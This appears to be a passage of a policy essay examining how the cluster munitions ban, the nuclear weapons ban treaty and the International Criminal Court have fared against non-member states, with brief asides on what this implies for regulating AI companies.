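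In July 2020 the group announced that it would move this work into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). It expected the change to resolve uncertainty about international standards and improve its brand (Hwang, *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector*). Hanwha first planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary but decided to sell it because of disadvantages in overseas sales (Hwang, *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management*). The buyer, a company set up mainly by employees who were moving to KDI, paid 7.8 billion won (roughly $7 million) for a block of shares, and the remaining shares were also to go to the employees (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business*).

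Demand was irregular. South Korea's defence ministry reported no production of cluster munitions in 2016 or 2020, which must have made the business easier for Hanwha to give up. But weak demand does not explain why Hanwha sold the business instead of leaving it idle. The reported reasons concern the group's other products and its investors. Hwang mentions that Hanwha Solutions, the group's solar and chemicals company, tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 and stopped, apparently because of the cluster munitions. Stigma therefore explains more of Hanwha's decision than of Textron's.

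Selling its cluster munitions business helped Hanwha. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded it since 2008, but lifted the exclusion after the fund's advisers concluded in May 2021 that the reason for it no longer applied (Council on Ethics, *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp*, 2021). The Norwegian pension company KLP readmitted Hanwha in November 2025, citing Hanwha's promise never to return to the business (KLP, *Decision to re-include companies*, 2025). Norway, which led the negotiations for the ban, is now one of the buyers of Hanwha's Chunmoo rocket launcher.

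None of this reduced the production of cluster munitions. KDI has developed a new cluster rocket of the type Chunmoo fires, and The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero to Produce Cheonmu Guided Missiles in Poland* suggests that exports of the launcher could help sell the rocket. The defence ministry confirmed that an unnamed contractor made cluster munitions in 2024. According to Bizhankook, KDI and Poongsan, South Korea's other manufacturer, have also received many inquiries from abroad since the weapon returned to prominence in Ukraine. The Norwegian fund's advisers had recommended excluding Poongsan in 2006, but exclusion mattered less to Poongsan than to Hanwha because Poongsan makes ammunition.

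### What investment bans can do

The treaty forbids members to help anyone make cluster munitions. It does not mention investment, but some governments interpret the ban on assistance as a ban on financing the companies that make these weapons. By 2017, ten states had passed laws against such investments and about 30 more had said they believed the treaty prohibited them, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. The campaign also counted 88 financial institutions with their own policies against them.

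These measures did not cut off manufacturers' funding. A year before Textron's last delivery in 2017, financial institutions still had nearly $25 billion invested in Textron and Orbital ATK, which made a key component of Textron's bomb. When a fund refuses to own shares in a large company, other investors can usually buy them.

Investment bans work better against companies that have other businesses to protect. A fund excludes the whole group, however small its cluster munitions business, so a diversified group has a good reason to close or sell that business, and investors will accept either. A company that sells little except the disputed product doesn't have that incentive, and neither would an AI company that mainly sells its models.

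Israel's experience was similar to South Korea's. Elbit Systems bought Israel's last manufacturer of cluster munitions in 2018 and confirmed in 2020 that it had ended production. By 2025 Israel was making them again, this time for the United States.

### American policy and the war in Ukraine

On 19 June 2008, three weeks after negotiators finished the treaty, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, signed a policy requiring American forces to stop using, after 2018, cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Only the CBU-105 met this standard, so the Pentagon would have had to give up more than 99.9 percent of its stock. An incomplete count in 2004 had put that stock at 5.5 million munitions containing about 728.5 million submunitions. The timing suggests that the treaty influenced the policy, but the 1 percent standard was older. The Pentagon had decided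 in 2001 to apply it to submunitions made from 2005 onward.

The Trump administration dropped the deadline in November 2017. Its policy called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility" and let regional commanders approve the use of older types until replacements were ready. No treaty like Amended Protocol II limited how far a president could relax the rules on cluster munitions.

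American forces nevertheless rarely used the weapon. Between the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 2020, they are known to have used it only once, in a strike in Yemen in December 2009. The Air Force said in 2016 that it had not used cluster munitions against the Islamic State.

The United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, when the Biden administration included them in an $800 million weapons package, according to Ukrinform's *Pentagon announces new assistance package to Ukraine containing cluster munitions*. Neither country belongs to the treaty. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them in urban areas where civilians live, and American officials said it had kept to the limits, according to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*.

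A larger transfer may follow, as the State Department told Congress in August 2026 that it was prepared to let Türkiye pass old American cluster munitions on to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, which together contain about 10 million submunitions. Türkiye is also outside the treaty, but it told the treaty's president in 2021 that it did not intend to transfer any cluster munitions. bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* reports that Congress made no formal objection in the 15 days it had to do so, and that talks on the sale were continuing.

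The plan involves a company from Bulgaria, which is a member of the treaty. The treaty forbids members to transfer cluster munitions even indirectly, so Article 21 would not excuse Bulgaria if it took part in the transfer. The members' collective response has been mild so far. A July 2026 working paper for their review conference lists "new transfers and use" among recent challenges to the treaty's norms and calls for a "principled response" (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

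The United States has also started buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the Pentagon, and there is evidence that the United States intends to resume production at home, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). The US Army had already approved an Israeli-designed shell that releases nine submunitions, just under the treaty's limit of ten. But the shell is an antipersonnel weapon, and the Cluster Munition Coalition thinks the Army's replacements may still fall under the ban.

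American diplomatic opposition to the treaty has also grown. The United States had abstained every year since 2015 on the UN General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty. In December 2025 it voted against, joined only by Russia, while 138 states voted in favour, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

### Use and production in 2026

Cluster Munition Monitor 2026, the campaigners' latest annual survey, found no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which are members, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Someone also used them in the north of Mali, a member, but the Monitor could not establish who. It also could not verify reports that Israel or the United States had used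 them in Iran.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the second-highest annual total the Monitor has recorded (Humanity & Inclusion, 2026). Ukraine accounted for 927 of them. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused the other 117, so the total reflects current use better than the equivalent landmine figure does.

Eighteen countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none belongs to the treaty. The 2026 survey found evidence of new production in nine of them: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. The 2025 edition found it in four. Another 18 countries have stopped making the weapon for good, and all except Argentina have joined the treaty. Companies in several countries outside the treaty also stopped, but their governments did not renounce production, and it has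 resumed in Israel and South Korea.

The treaty now has 112 members. Between them, 42 have destroyed all the stocks they declared, 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the ban. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, four days before the members' annual meeting, which it did not attend. The withdrawal took effect in March 2025, months before Lithuania also left the landmine ban.

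Lithuania's government gave several reasons for leaving the treaty. Russia was using cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, and Lithuania had decided that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools," including cluster munitions. It also complained that no other state in the region had followed it into the treaty, with its neighbours Latvia, Poland, Belarus and Russia all staying out. Lithuania promised to choose munitions with self-destruct features and to keep to the laws of war. American officials have made similar promises when defending the weapon.

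Lithuania, the only member to have withdrawn from the treaty, had never used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions, so it gave up almost nothing by being a member until it felt threatened. It had been a lead sponsor of the first UN resolution supporting the treaty, in 2015. More than 47 states expressed concern or regret at its withdrawal, and the members offered it "a constructive dialogue."

### Were the weapons any use?

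Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that campaigners succeeded against landmines and cluster munitions by opening a public debate about which weapons were acceptable, a question that commanders and arms control diplomats had been used to deciding among themselves. The campaigners compared what the weapons actually did with principles from the laws of war that armies already claimed to follow, such as sparing civilians. Petrova calls this "immanent critique", or criticism of a practice by its own standards.

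American officials defended the CBU-105 cluster bomb by saying that less than 1 percent of its submunitions failed. Because this was a factual claim rather than a military judgement, outsiders could test it, and Human Rights Watch's researchers did so by examining remnants of the weapon in Yemen.

Petrova is responding to realists, who think that states ban only weapons they have no use for. The war in Ukraine shows that cluster munitions still have uses, at least for an army short of ordinary shells. But the evidence supports a milder version of the realist view fairly well, namely that most of the governments that gave up cluster munitions did not expect to need them soon. Finland, Poland, Greece and South Korea, which had more reason to expect a land war, never joined the ban. South Korean officials told the United States in 2007 that they could not replace their stocks for at least 20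 years.

Replacement weapons also made restraint easier. Since 2015 the United States has produced a rocket warhead that scatters 160,000 tungsten fragments instead of submunitions, to replace one of its main cluster rockets. Where the Army had no such substitute, as with artillery shells, it kept looking for new submunitions.

Petrova also claims that the two treaties "restrained US policy and undermined its legitimacy." That claim was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now, after the transfers to Ukraine and the contract with Israel. Her account depends on a public that can put pressure on decision-makers. In Rhode Island, protesters chained themselves to the doors of Textron's headquarters, and in Washington the House came within a few votes of restricting the company's exports. Manufacturers in Russia, Iran and North Korea have little reason to fear such protests or votes.

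## The 2017 nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a harder test than the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, because many of the states outside those treaties had little need for the weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the nuclear ban: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They treat nuclear weapons as central to their security because, under the theory of deterrence, a state is safer from attack if it can retaliate with them. The United States also promises this protection, known as the nuclear umbrella, to its allies, and they have stayed out too.

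The ban grew out of frustration with an older treaty. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons while they work towards disarmament, and its other members promise never to acquire any. Many of those members came to believe that the five were not working towards disarmament as they had promised.

### Negotiation by majority vote

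Supporters of the ban were able to work through the UN General Assembly, unlike the landmine campaigners, who had to leave the UN. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a negotiating conference. The conference followed the Assembly's rules, so two-thirds of the states voting could decide any matter of substance and no state had a veto.

The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports that the United States pressed Japan to do the same. Japan's delegation came to the opening, denounced the effort and left. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, because its parliament insisted.

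On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. As Baron and colleagues point out, none of the 122 had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's for protection. Members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, help anyone else to do so, or host another country's weapons. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to take effect, which it did on 22 January 2021. By December 2026, 101 states had signed or joined it, according to a newsletter from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), republished by nuclear-news as *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for helping to bring the treaty about.

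### How the nuclear-armed states and their allies responded

On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that they did not intend to ever join the treaty. In October 2018, all five of the NPT's nuclear-armed members made a similar statement and added that the treaty did not contribute to customary international law. This statement would help them claim exemption as persistent objectors if a ban ever became customary law.

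The United States also tried to stop the treaty from taking effect. The Associated Press reported that in October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of the fifty it needed, the Trump administration wrote to governments that had ratified it, told them they had made a strategic error and urged them to withdraw. None did, and within days Honduras became the fiftieth country to ratify.

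American allies had more to lose, and no NATO member has joined. The cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in joint military operations with non-members, but the nuclear ban has no such clause. Several NATO members also host American nuclear bombs that their own pilots would drop in a war, and these countries would have to give up that role to comply. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024.

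Even attending the members' meetings has become contentious. Germany and Norway sent observers in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2025. Japan also declined to send observers. Its foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, said the growing split between states that rely on deterrence and states that want a total ban was undermining efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (Nippon.com, *Mixed Message*).

Some investors have acted in line with the treaty. The Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund had begun excluding such companies by 2006, more than a decade before the treaty. Exclusion also puts less pressure on these companies than it did on Hanwha, because their customers are governments that consider nuclear weapons essential and will pay for them.

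### The arsenals since 2017

The world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and about 12,190 in January 2026. These totals include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, and the United States and Russia have been dismantling theirs since long before the treaty, so a better measure is the number of warheads that armed forces could use. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, puts this at 9,745, about 130 more than a year earlier. All nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals, and most deployed new nuclear-armed or nuclear-capable systems in 2025.

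China is modernising its arsenal fastest, and grew it from about 600 warheads to about 620 in a year, according to Startmag's *Nuclear race*. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in March 2021, two months after the ban took effect.

The build-up has obvious causes unrelated to the treaty, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China. It might have been faster without the ban, but it is hard to name a decision about warheads, missiles or bombers that any of the nine nuclear-armed governments made differently because of the treaty. The treaty also cannot explain why they have not used the weapons, because that restraint dates from 1945.

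### Survey experiments in Japan and the United States

ICAN's strategy is to turn the public against nuclear weapons, including in countries whose governments rely on them. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog ran matching experiments in Japan and the United States in August 2019 to test how firm public support for the treaty was.

The Japanese experiment was an online survey of 1,333 people, with quotas for age, gender and prefecture. Everyone read a short description of the treaty, and the researchers then split them at random into five groups. A baseline group of 260 went straight to the question of whether Japan should join. The other groups first read a reason to oppose it:

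- **Security:** the treaty might weaken the American nuclear umbrella.
- **Institutions:** it has no effective way to verify disarmament.
- **Norms:** it might damage the NPT.
- **Social pressure:** 74 percent of other respondents opposed it. (The researchers had made this up, and told participants so afterwards.)

In the baseline group, 75 percent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 percent did not and the rest were undecided. None of the four arguments made a statistically significant difference, and support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group. The groups were big enough to detect a large shift, but not one of a few points. The baseline may be somewhat high, because the survey opened on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when Japanese news covers the subject heavily. A poll by the broadcaster NHK the same year found 65.9 percent in favour.

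Americans were much easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons surveyed 1,219 people for *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). Gibbons and Herzog's *75 years after Hiroshima, here are 4 things to know* reports that 64.7 percent of those who saw no counter-argument wanted the United States to ratify the treaty. Support was 45.5 percent in the group that reacted most strongly to a government criticism.

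Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no significant errors and reproduced the effects. The argument about weak verification cut support for the treaty by 19.1 percentage points, and the security argument cut it by 17. Claiming that most other people opposed the treaty cut support by 10.4 points. The argument about damage to the NPT had the smallest and least certain effect, a drop of 8.4 points with a standard error of 4.4. The security argument reduced women's support by 27.6 points and men's by only 7.5, though women had supported the treaty more to begin with.

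None of the arguments did much to change Americans' general opposition to nuclear weapons. People could still want a world without them while deciding that this treaty was a poor way to get there. A government that wants to stay out therefore only has to find fault with the treaty, without defending nuclear weapons to its voters.

The experiments measure how well support for the treaty survives criticism. They can't show that the treaty created that support, because every respondent read about it before answering, and Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons is decades older than the ban. The results may also be out of date. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, their reply to the replication, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) wondered what they would find after Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

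### Support for the ban and for the bomb

*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, conducted in June 2023, more than a year into the war. About 75 percent of people in countries under a nuclear guarantee supported the ban, compared with 77 percent in non-nuclear countries without one.

Many of the same people also supported nuclear deterrence. In every country surveyed, a majority would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on one of its allies. Across the whole sample, 53 percent would approve even if the attack was conventional. In South Korea, 69 percent wanted their country to build its own nuclear weapons, as did 56 percent in Nigeria, which has ratified the ban.

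The question's wording probably explains part of this. The survey described the treaty as one that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide," and a person can favour that while opposing disarmament by their own side alone. For an American ally, joining the treaty today would be closer to one-sided disarmament.

*Japan's Nuclear Arms Dilemma* (Akiyama, 2026) found the same mixture in a 2023 survey of 1,200 Japanese people. Nearly 67 percent thought promoting disarmament should be a high priority in foreign policy, and close to 87 percent valued the American nuclear umbrella. Only 19 percent thought the United States should retaliate with nuclear weapons if Japan were attacked, which is hard to reconcile with the majorities in the 24-country survey. Answers about nuclear war seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

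Public approval of the ban has not constrained governments, which is a problem for its supporters. In a 2019 survey, three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted their country to join, but their government later declined even to observe the treaty's meetings. Voters who like the treaty but also want to stay under an ally's nuclear umbrella are unlikely to vote out a government for staying out of the treaty.

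### The first review conference

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus is easier to reach among states that already agree. In the declaration, members challenged what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on all non-parties to join, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

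The most practical result was an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. Members can set this up without the nuclear-armed states, but they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

One of the bluntest assessments of the treaty came from a friendly organisation, the Arms Control Association. In its statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" and was not, by itself, an adequate response to rising nuclear risks. She urged members to press the United States, Russia and China for more modest steps, such as freezing the size of their forces and returning to talks.

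### Is it too early to judge?

Supporters answer that nobody expected the nuclear-armed states to sign within a few years. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, called the treaty "a daring act of self-empowerment" by states without the weapons. On this view, the treaty is meant to make nuclear weapons harder to justify, starting in US allies, and this could take decades. These allies have elections and active peace movements, and the United States needs their bases and aircraft for its nuclear plans in Europe. Each new ratification also gives campaigners there a chance to reopen the debate.

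This is a reasonable theory, and nine years is a short time to test it. But if stigma were building among allies, there should be early signs, such as more observers at meetings or a host country asking for the removal of American bombs. Most signs since 2022 suggest the opposite. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, a nuclear alliance. Akiyama reports that Japanese media are discussing whether the government will drop its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country. A commentary on humanitarian agreements from Uppsala University (2026) observed that states are often willing to trade civilian protection for national security when they feel threatened, as the landmine withdrawals also showed.

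Critics doubt that waiting will help. IRSEM's *The TPNW enters into force*, from the French defence ministry's research institute, objects that the treaty binds only its members, all of whom had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty is very shallow for its members. Supporters can fairly reply that it was meant to put pressure on outsiders, which a treaty can do even if it requires little of its members. But that reply holds only if the treaty does create pressure, and so far it has created very little.

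### Pressure on democracies alone

IRSEM also accuses ICAN of stigmatising only some of the states that rely on deterrence. A broader version of this complaint is that shaming works through newspapers, elections, courts and shareholders, which can restrain the British or French government but hardly the Russian, Chinese or North Korean one. On this view, a successful campaign might lead democracies to disarm while their rivals kept their weapons, which would make the nuclear balance more dangerous for the democracies.

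The treaty does seem to put more pressure on democracies than on authoritarian states. The Dutch parliament got a reluctant government to attend the negotiations, and nothing comparable has happened in Russia or North Korea. ICAN can argue that the treaty's rules are the same for everyone and that the campaign criticises every nuclear-armed state, but this criticism doesn't put the same pressure on each of them.

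The feared result has not happened, however. Britain and France have kept their arsenals, NATO has grown, and US allies have stayed under its nuclear umbrella. Democratic governments have resisted the campaign quite well, and the American experiment suggests that one reason is that official criticism of a treaty can change the minds of a large share of its supporters. The complaint therefore applies more to what the ban might do if it became powerful than to anything it has done.

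It would carry more weight in AI. American companies face journalists, investors and elected legislators, so a campaign based on stigma could slow them well before it affected their Chinese competitors. That would give the US government an argument for staying out, and the survey evidence suggests that many American voters would accept it.

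## The International Criminal Court and American retaliation

The nuclear-armed states could mostly ignore the ban on their weapons, but the 1998 Rome Statute was harder to ignore because it gave a court power over some people whose governments have never joined. That court, the International Criminal Court in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The United States has fought the Court's power over people from non-member states on and off since 2002, and in October 2026 it put the Court itself under sanctions.

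### How the Court reaches outsiders

Under Article 12, the Court has jurisdiction if the accused is a citizen of a member state or if the crime took place on a member's territory. Afghanistan joined in 2003, so an American soldier who committed a war crime there could stand trial in The Hague even though the United States is not a member. The UN Security Council can also refer crimes committed in non-member states. Its permanent members can veto a referral that threatens them, but they cannot veto the Court's jurisdiction under Article 12.

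A government can protect its citizens from the Court by genuinely investigating them itself, because the Court then cannot take the case. American officials have found this protection unconvincing because the Court's own judges decide whether an investigation is genuine.

The United States argues that no state should have to answer to an international tribunal it has not accepted. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller agrees that this is a core principle of international law when the defendants are states. But any state may try foreigners for crimes committed on its own soil, and may try some atrocities wherever they happened. If each state can do this alone, he argues, a group of them should be able to give that power to a court. He is less comfortable with another of the Court's arguments, which he calls "somewhat daring." In a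 case about Myanmar, the Court argued that its founders could create an institution with authority beyond its membership, as the founders of the UN did.

The territorial argument doesn't require the consent of the defendant's government. A tourist who kills someone in France cannot object that his own government never agreed to French criminal law. The best American reply is that soldiers, unlike tourists, act on orders, so a soldier's trial can become a trial of his government's policy, before judges that government had no part in choosing.

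The Court also provoked a stronger reaction than the weapons bans did because its practical stakes were higher. Those treaties could at most embarrass American officials, whereas the Court can threaten individual officers and ministers with prison for what they do in any of 125 countries. A state that rarely sends troops abroad has little to fear from this, but the United States sends them there constantly.

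### The 2002 law and the bilateral agreements

Bill Clinton signed the Rome Statute in December 2000 but never sent it to the Senate. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that it did not intend to join, which freed it from a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Two months later it threatened to veto UN peacekeeping missions unless the Security Council gave non-parties' peacekeepers immunity from the court. The Council granted the immunity for a year and renewed it once. In 2004, after the photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib, the United States could not find the votes for another renewal.

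Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in August 2002. It restricted cooperation with the Court and allowed the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans the Court was holding. Critics called it the Hague Invasion Act. Its more practical section cut off military aid to countries that had joined the Court, with exemptions for NATO countries and some other allies. Other members could keep their aid by promising never to surrender Americans to the Court.

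These promises relied on Article 98 of the Rome Statute, which stops the Court from asking a state to hand someone over if doing so would breach certain agreements with another country. The drafters mainly had in mind existing arrangements for troops stationed abroad, and the European Union objected that the American version went too far. The United States had still signed about a hundred such agreements by 2005. It suspended military aid to 35 countries in July 2003, and Congress later threatened some economic aid too.

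The cuts also hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American armies, and in 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to shooting oneself in the foot. Congress had removed the restrictions on military aid by 2008.

Brazil, South Africa and Costa Rica were among the countries that refused to sign. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley used the American campaign to test whether states keep treaty promises under pressure. She compared the states that signed with those that refused, looking at their ties to the United States, how much they valued the Court, and the strength of their rule of law. Material interests alone did not explain who signed. States that valued the Court more were more likely to refuse, as were members with a strong rule of law. Kelley took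 the latter finding as a sign that some governments thought they should keep a promise because they had made it.

Downs and colleagues would object that the states most willing to resist were also the most willing to join, so membership may have changed little. Kelley's result about the rule of law is a partial answer, because it suggests a reason for refusing beyond liking the Court. It is also encouraging for other agreements that a powerful outsider dislikes, because many fairly weak states gave up American money for a court that was only a few years old and had not yet tried anyone.

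No member left because of the campaign, and no state has ever had to use the agreements, since the Court has never asked one to surrender an American.

### Darfur, Libya and Ukraine

American policy softened once the Court turned to other countries' crimes. In March 2005 the United States abstained when the Security Council referred the atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, to the Court, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya. Neither country was a member of the Court. Both resolutions exempted personnel from other non-member countries who took part in authorised military operations there, so the United States helped extend the Court's jurisdiction to non-members while keeping its own personnel exempt.

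The United States later gave the Court more practical help. When the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda walked into the American embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to go to The Hague, American diplomats helped get him there. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Biden administration shared evidence with the Court's investigators, and Biden called the 2023 arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin justified. Russia is not a member of the Court, and the Court's claim to jurisdiction over Putin rests on the same territorial principle that the United States rejects for Americans. This suggests that American governments object less to the principle than to its use against themselves and their allies.

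### From visa bans to sanctions

The Court's prosecutors asked in 2017 to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged torture by American soldiers and intelligence officers. The first Trump administration revoked the visa of the chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, in April 2019. A week later judges refused to authorise the investigation, partly because they thought investigators were unlikely to get cooperation. Appeals judges reversed that decision in March 2020. Trump responded with an order allowing sanctions on the Court's staff, and in September he applied it to Bensouda and one of her colleagues. Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021.

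Trump returned to sanctions within weeks of starting his second term. His order of 6 February 2025 cited the Court's warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court*. Israel is also not a member of the Court, but the Court treats Palestine as one and so claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza.

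The Trump administration first sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In June it sanctioned four judges, two for authorising the Afghanistan investigation and two for the Israeli warrants (Willkie, *United States sanctions four ICC judges*, 2025). In July it extended the sanctions to Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert who had worked with the Court. It then sanctioned two more judges and two deputy prosecutors (Axios, *Trump administration imposes fresh sanctions on ICC officials*), followed by another two judges after a ruling against Israel. In August 2026 the U.S. State Department added the Court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer (*Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat*, 2026). By then the United States had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, according to Duval's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (2026).

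The sanctions freeze any assets these people have in the United States, but most of the damage happens elsewhere. The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* notes that nearly every bank that operates internationally depends on the American financial system. According to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions*, foreign companies can also be penalized for causing an American firm to break the rules, and they risk sanctions themselves if they give "material support" to someone on the list. A European bank may therefore close a judge's account even though no European law requires it to.

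Andersen (2026), in *Stängda konton*, described how senior lawyers at the Court had their credit cards blocked, had their bank accounts frozen and lost access to digital services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court, told Le Monde in 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that a hotel booking in France had been cancelled. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the Court as a whole. The Court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package. In 2025 it also paid its staff months of salary in advance, in case its banks stopped serving it.

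### Sanctions on the whole Court

In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a diplomatic campaign to take the Court apart "brick by brick, if necessary," according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). The campaign includes persuading members to leave. On 9 October, the administration sanctioned the Court itself. Rubio promised to end the Court if it did not "end its threats."

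*'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions will cut the Court off from American financial services and technology companies, and even from using dollars. They do not fully apply yet, because a licence lets companies maintain or wind down their dealings with the Court until 7 April 2027. *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) notes that the State Department has presented this six-month period as time for members to address American concerns. The main American demand, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (Van den Berg, 2026), is that the Court should have power only over citizens of its members, which would remove the rule that makes the Court matter to countries that have not joined.

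In 2003, the United States withheld aid it had been giving. Sanctions are much stronger because they can cut the Court off from services it needs to operate. The Court depended on American software and on banks that need dollars, although its members had assumed they could run it despite American opposition.

### Whether the retaliation has worked

On 12 November 2026, five weeks after the new sanctions, judges closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that covered American troops. That part had been dormant since 2021, when Khan set it aside because evidence was hard to get, and the prosecutors have appealed against closing it, so the timing alone does not show that the Court gave in. The judges cited "significant limitations" on the prosecutors' ability to investigate but did not explain them, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to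 Taliban crimes* (2026).

Even if the judges were sincere, the outcome favours the United States. A non-party has no duty to provide witnesses or documents, and without them an investigation can fail for ordinary legal reasons. The 2019 refusal to authorise the inquiry, Khan's 2021 decision and the 2026 ruling all left Americans safer from prosecution. Pressure probably influenced at least one of these decisions, but nobody outside the Court can say which.

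The United States has not achieved its larger aim. The Express Tribune's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026) points out that the ruling leaves the Rome Statute unchanged, so a future prosecutor could still investigate Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory. The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant also remain in force.

China and Russia have now joined the American campaign against the Court. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin issued a declaration warning the Court against "abusing its jurisdiction," according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026). They want it to exempt sitting heads of state. The three governments agree on little else about international justice, but none is a party to the Court's statute and each could one day be a target.

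### Does the Court deter violence?

In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) examined whether the Court reduces the killing of civilians. They compared deliberate killings by governments and rebel groups in countries with a history of civil war, before and after those countries joined the Court and as its prosecutors became more active. They distinguished prosecutorial deterrence, a leader's fear of a trial, from social deterrence, the fear of losing support or recognition at home and abroad.

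Governments that had joined the Court tended to kill fewer civilians, and its investigations seemed to strengthen the effect. The results for rebels were weaker and came mostly from groups that wanted foreign governments to accept them, such as secessionists. Fear of losing legitimacy would explain this, since a group that doesn't need anyone's approval has less to lose from a warrant.

A government that already meant to stop killing civilians may be more willing to join, so some of the difference probably comes from which governments join. The study also provides little evidence about powerful outsiders, because it uses non-parties mainly as a comparison for members and examines violence in countries with civil wars rather than the conduct of foreign armies. It does not test whether Article 12 made American soldiers in Afghanistan or Russian soldiers in Ukraine behave better.

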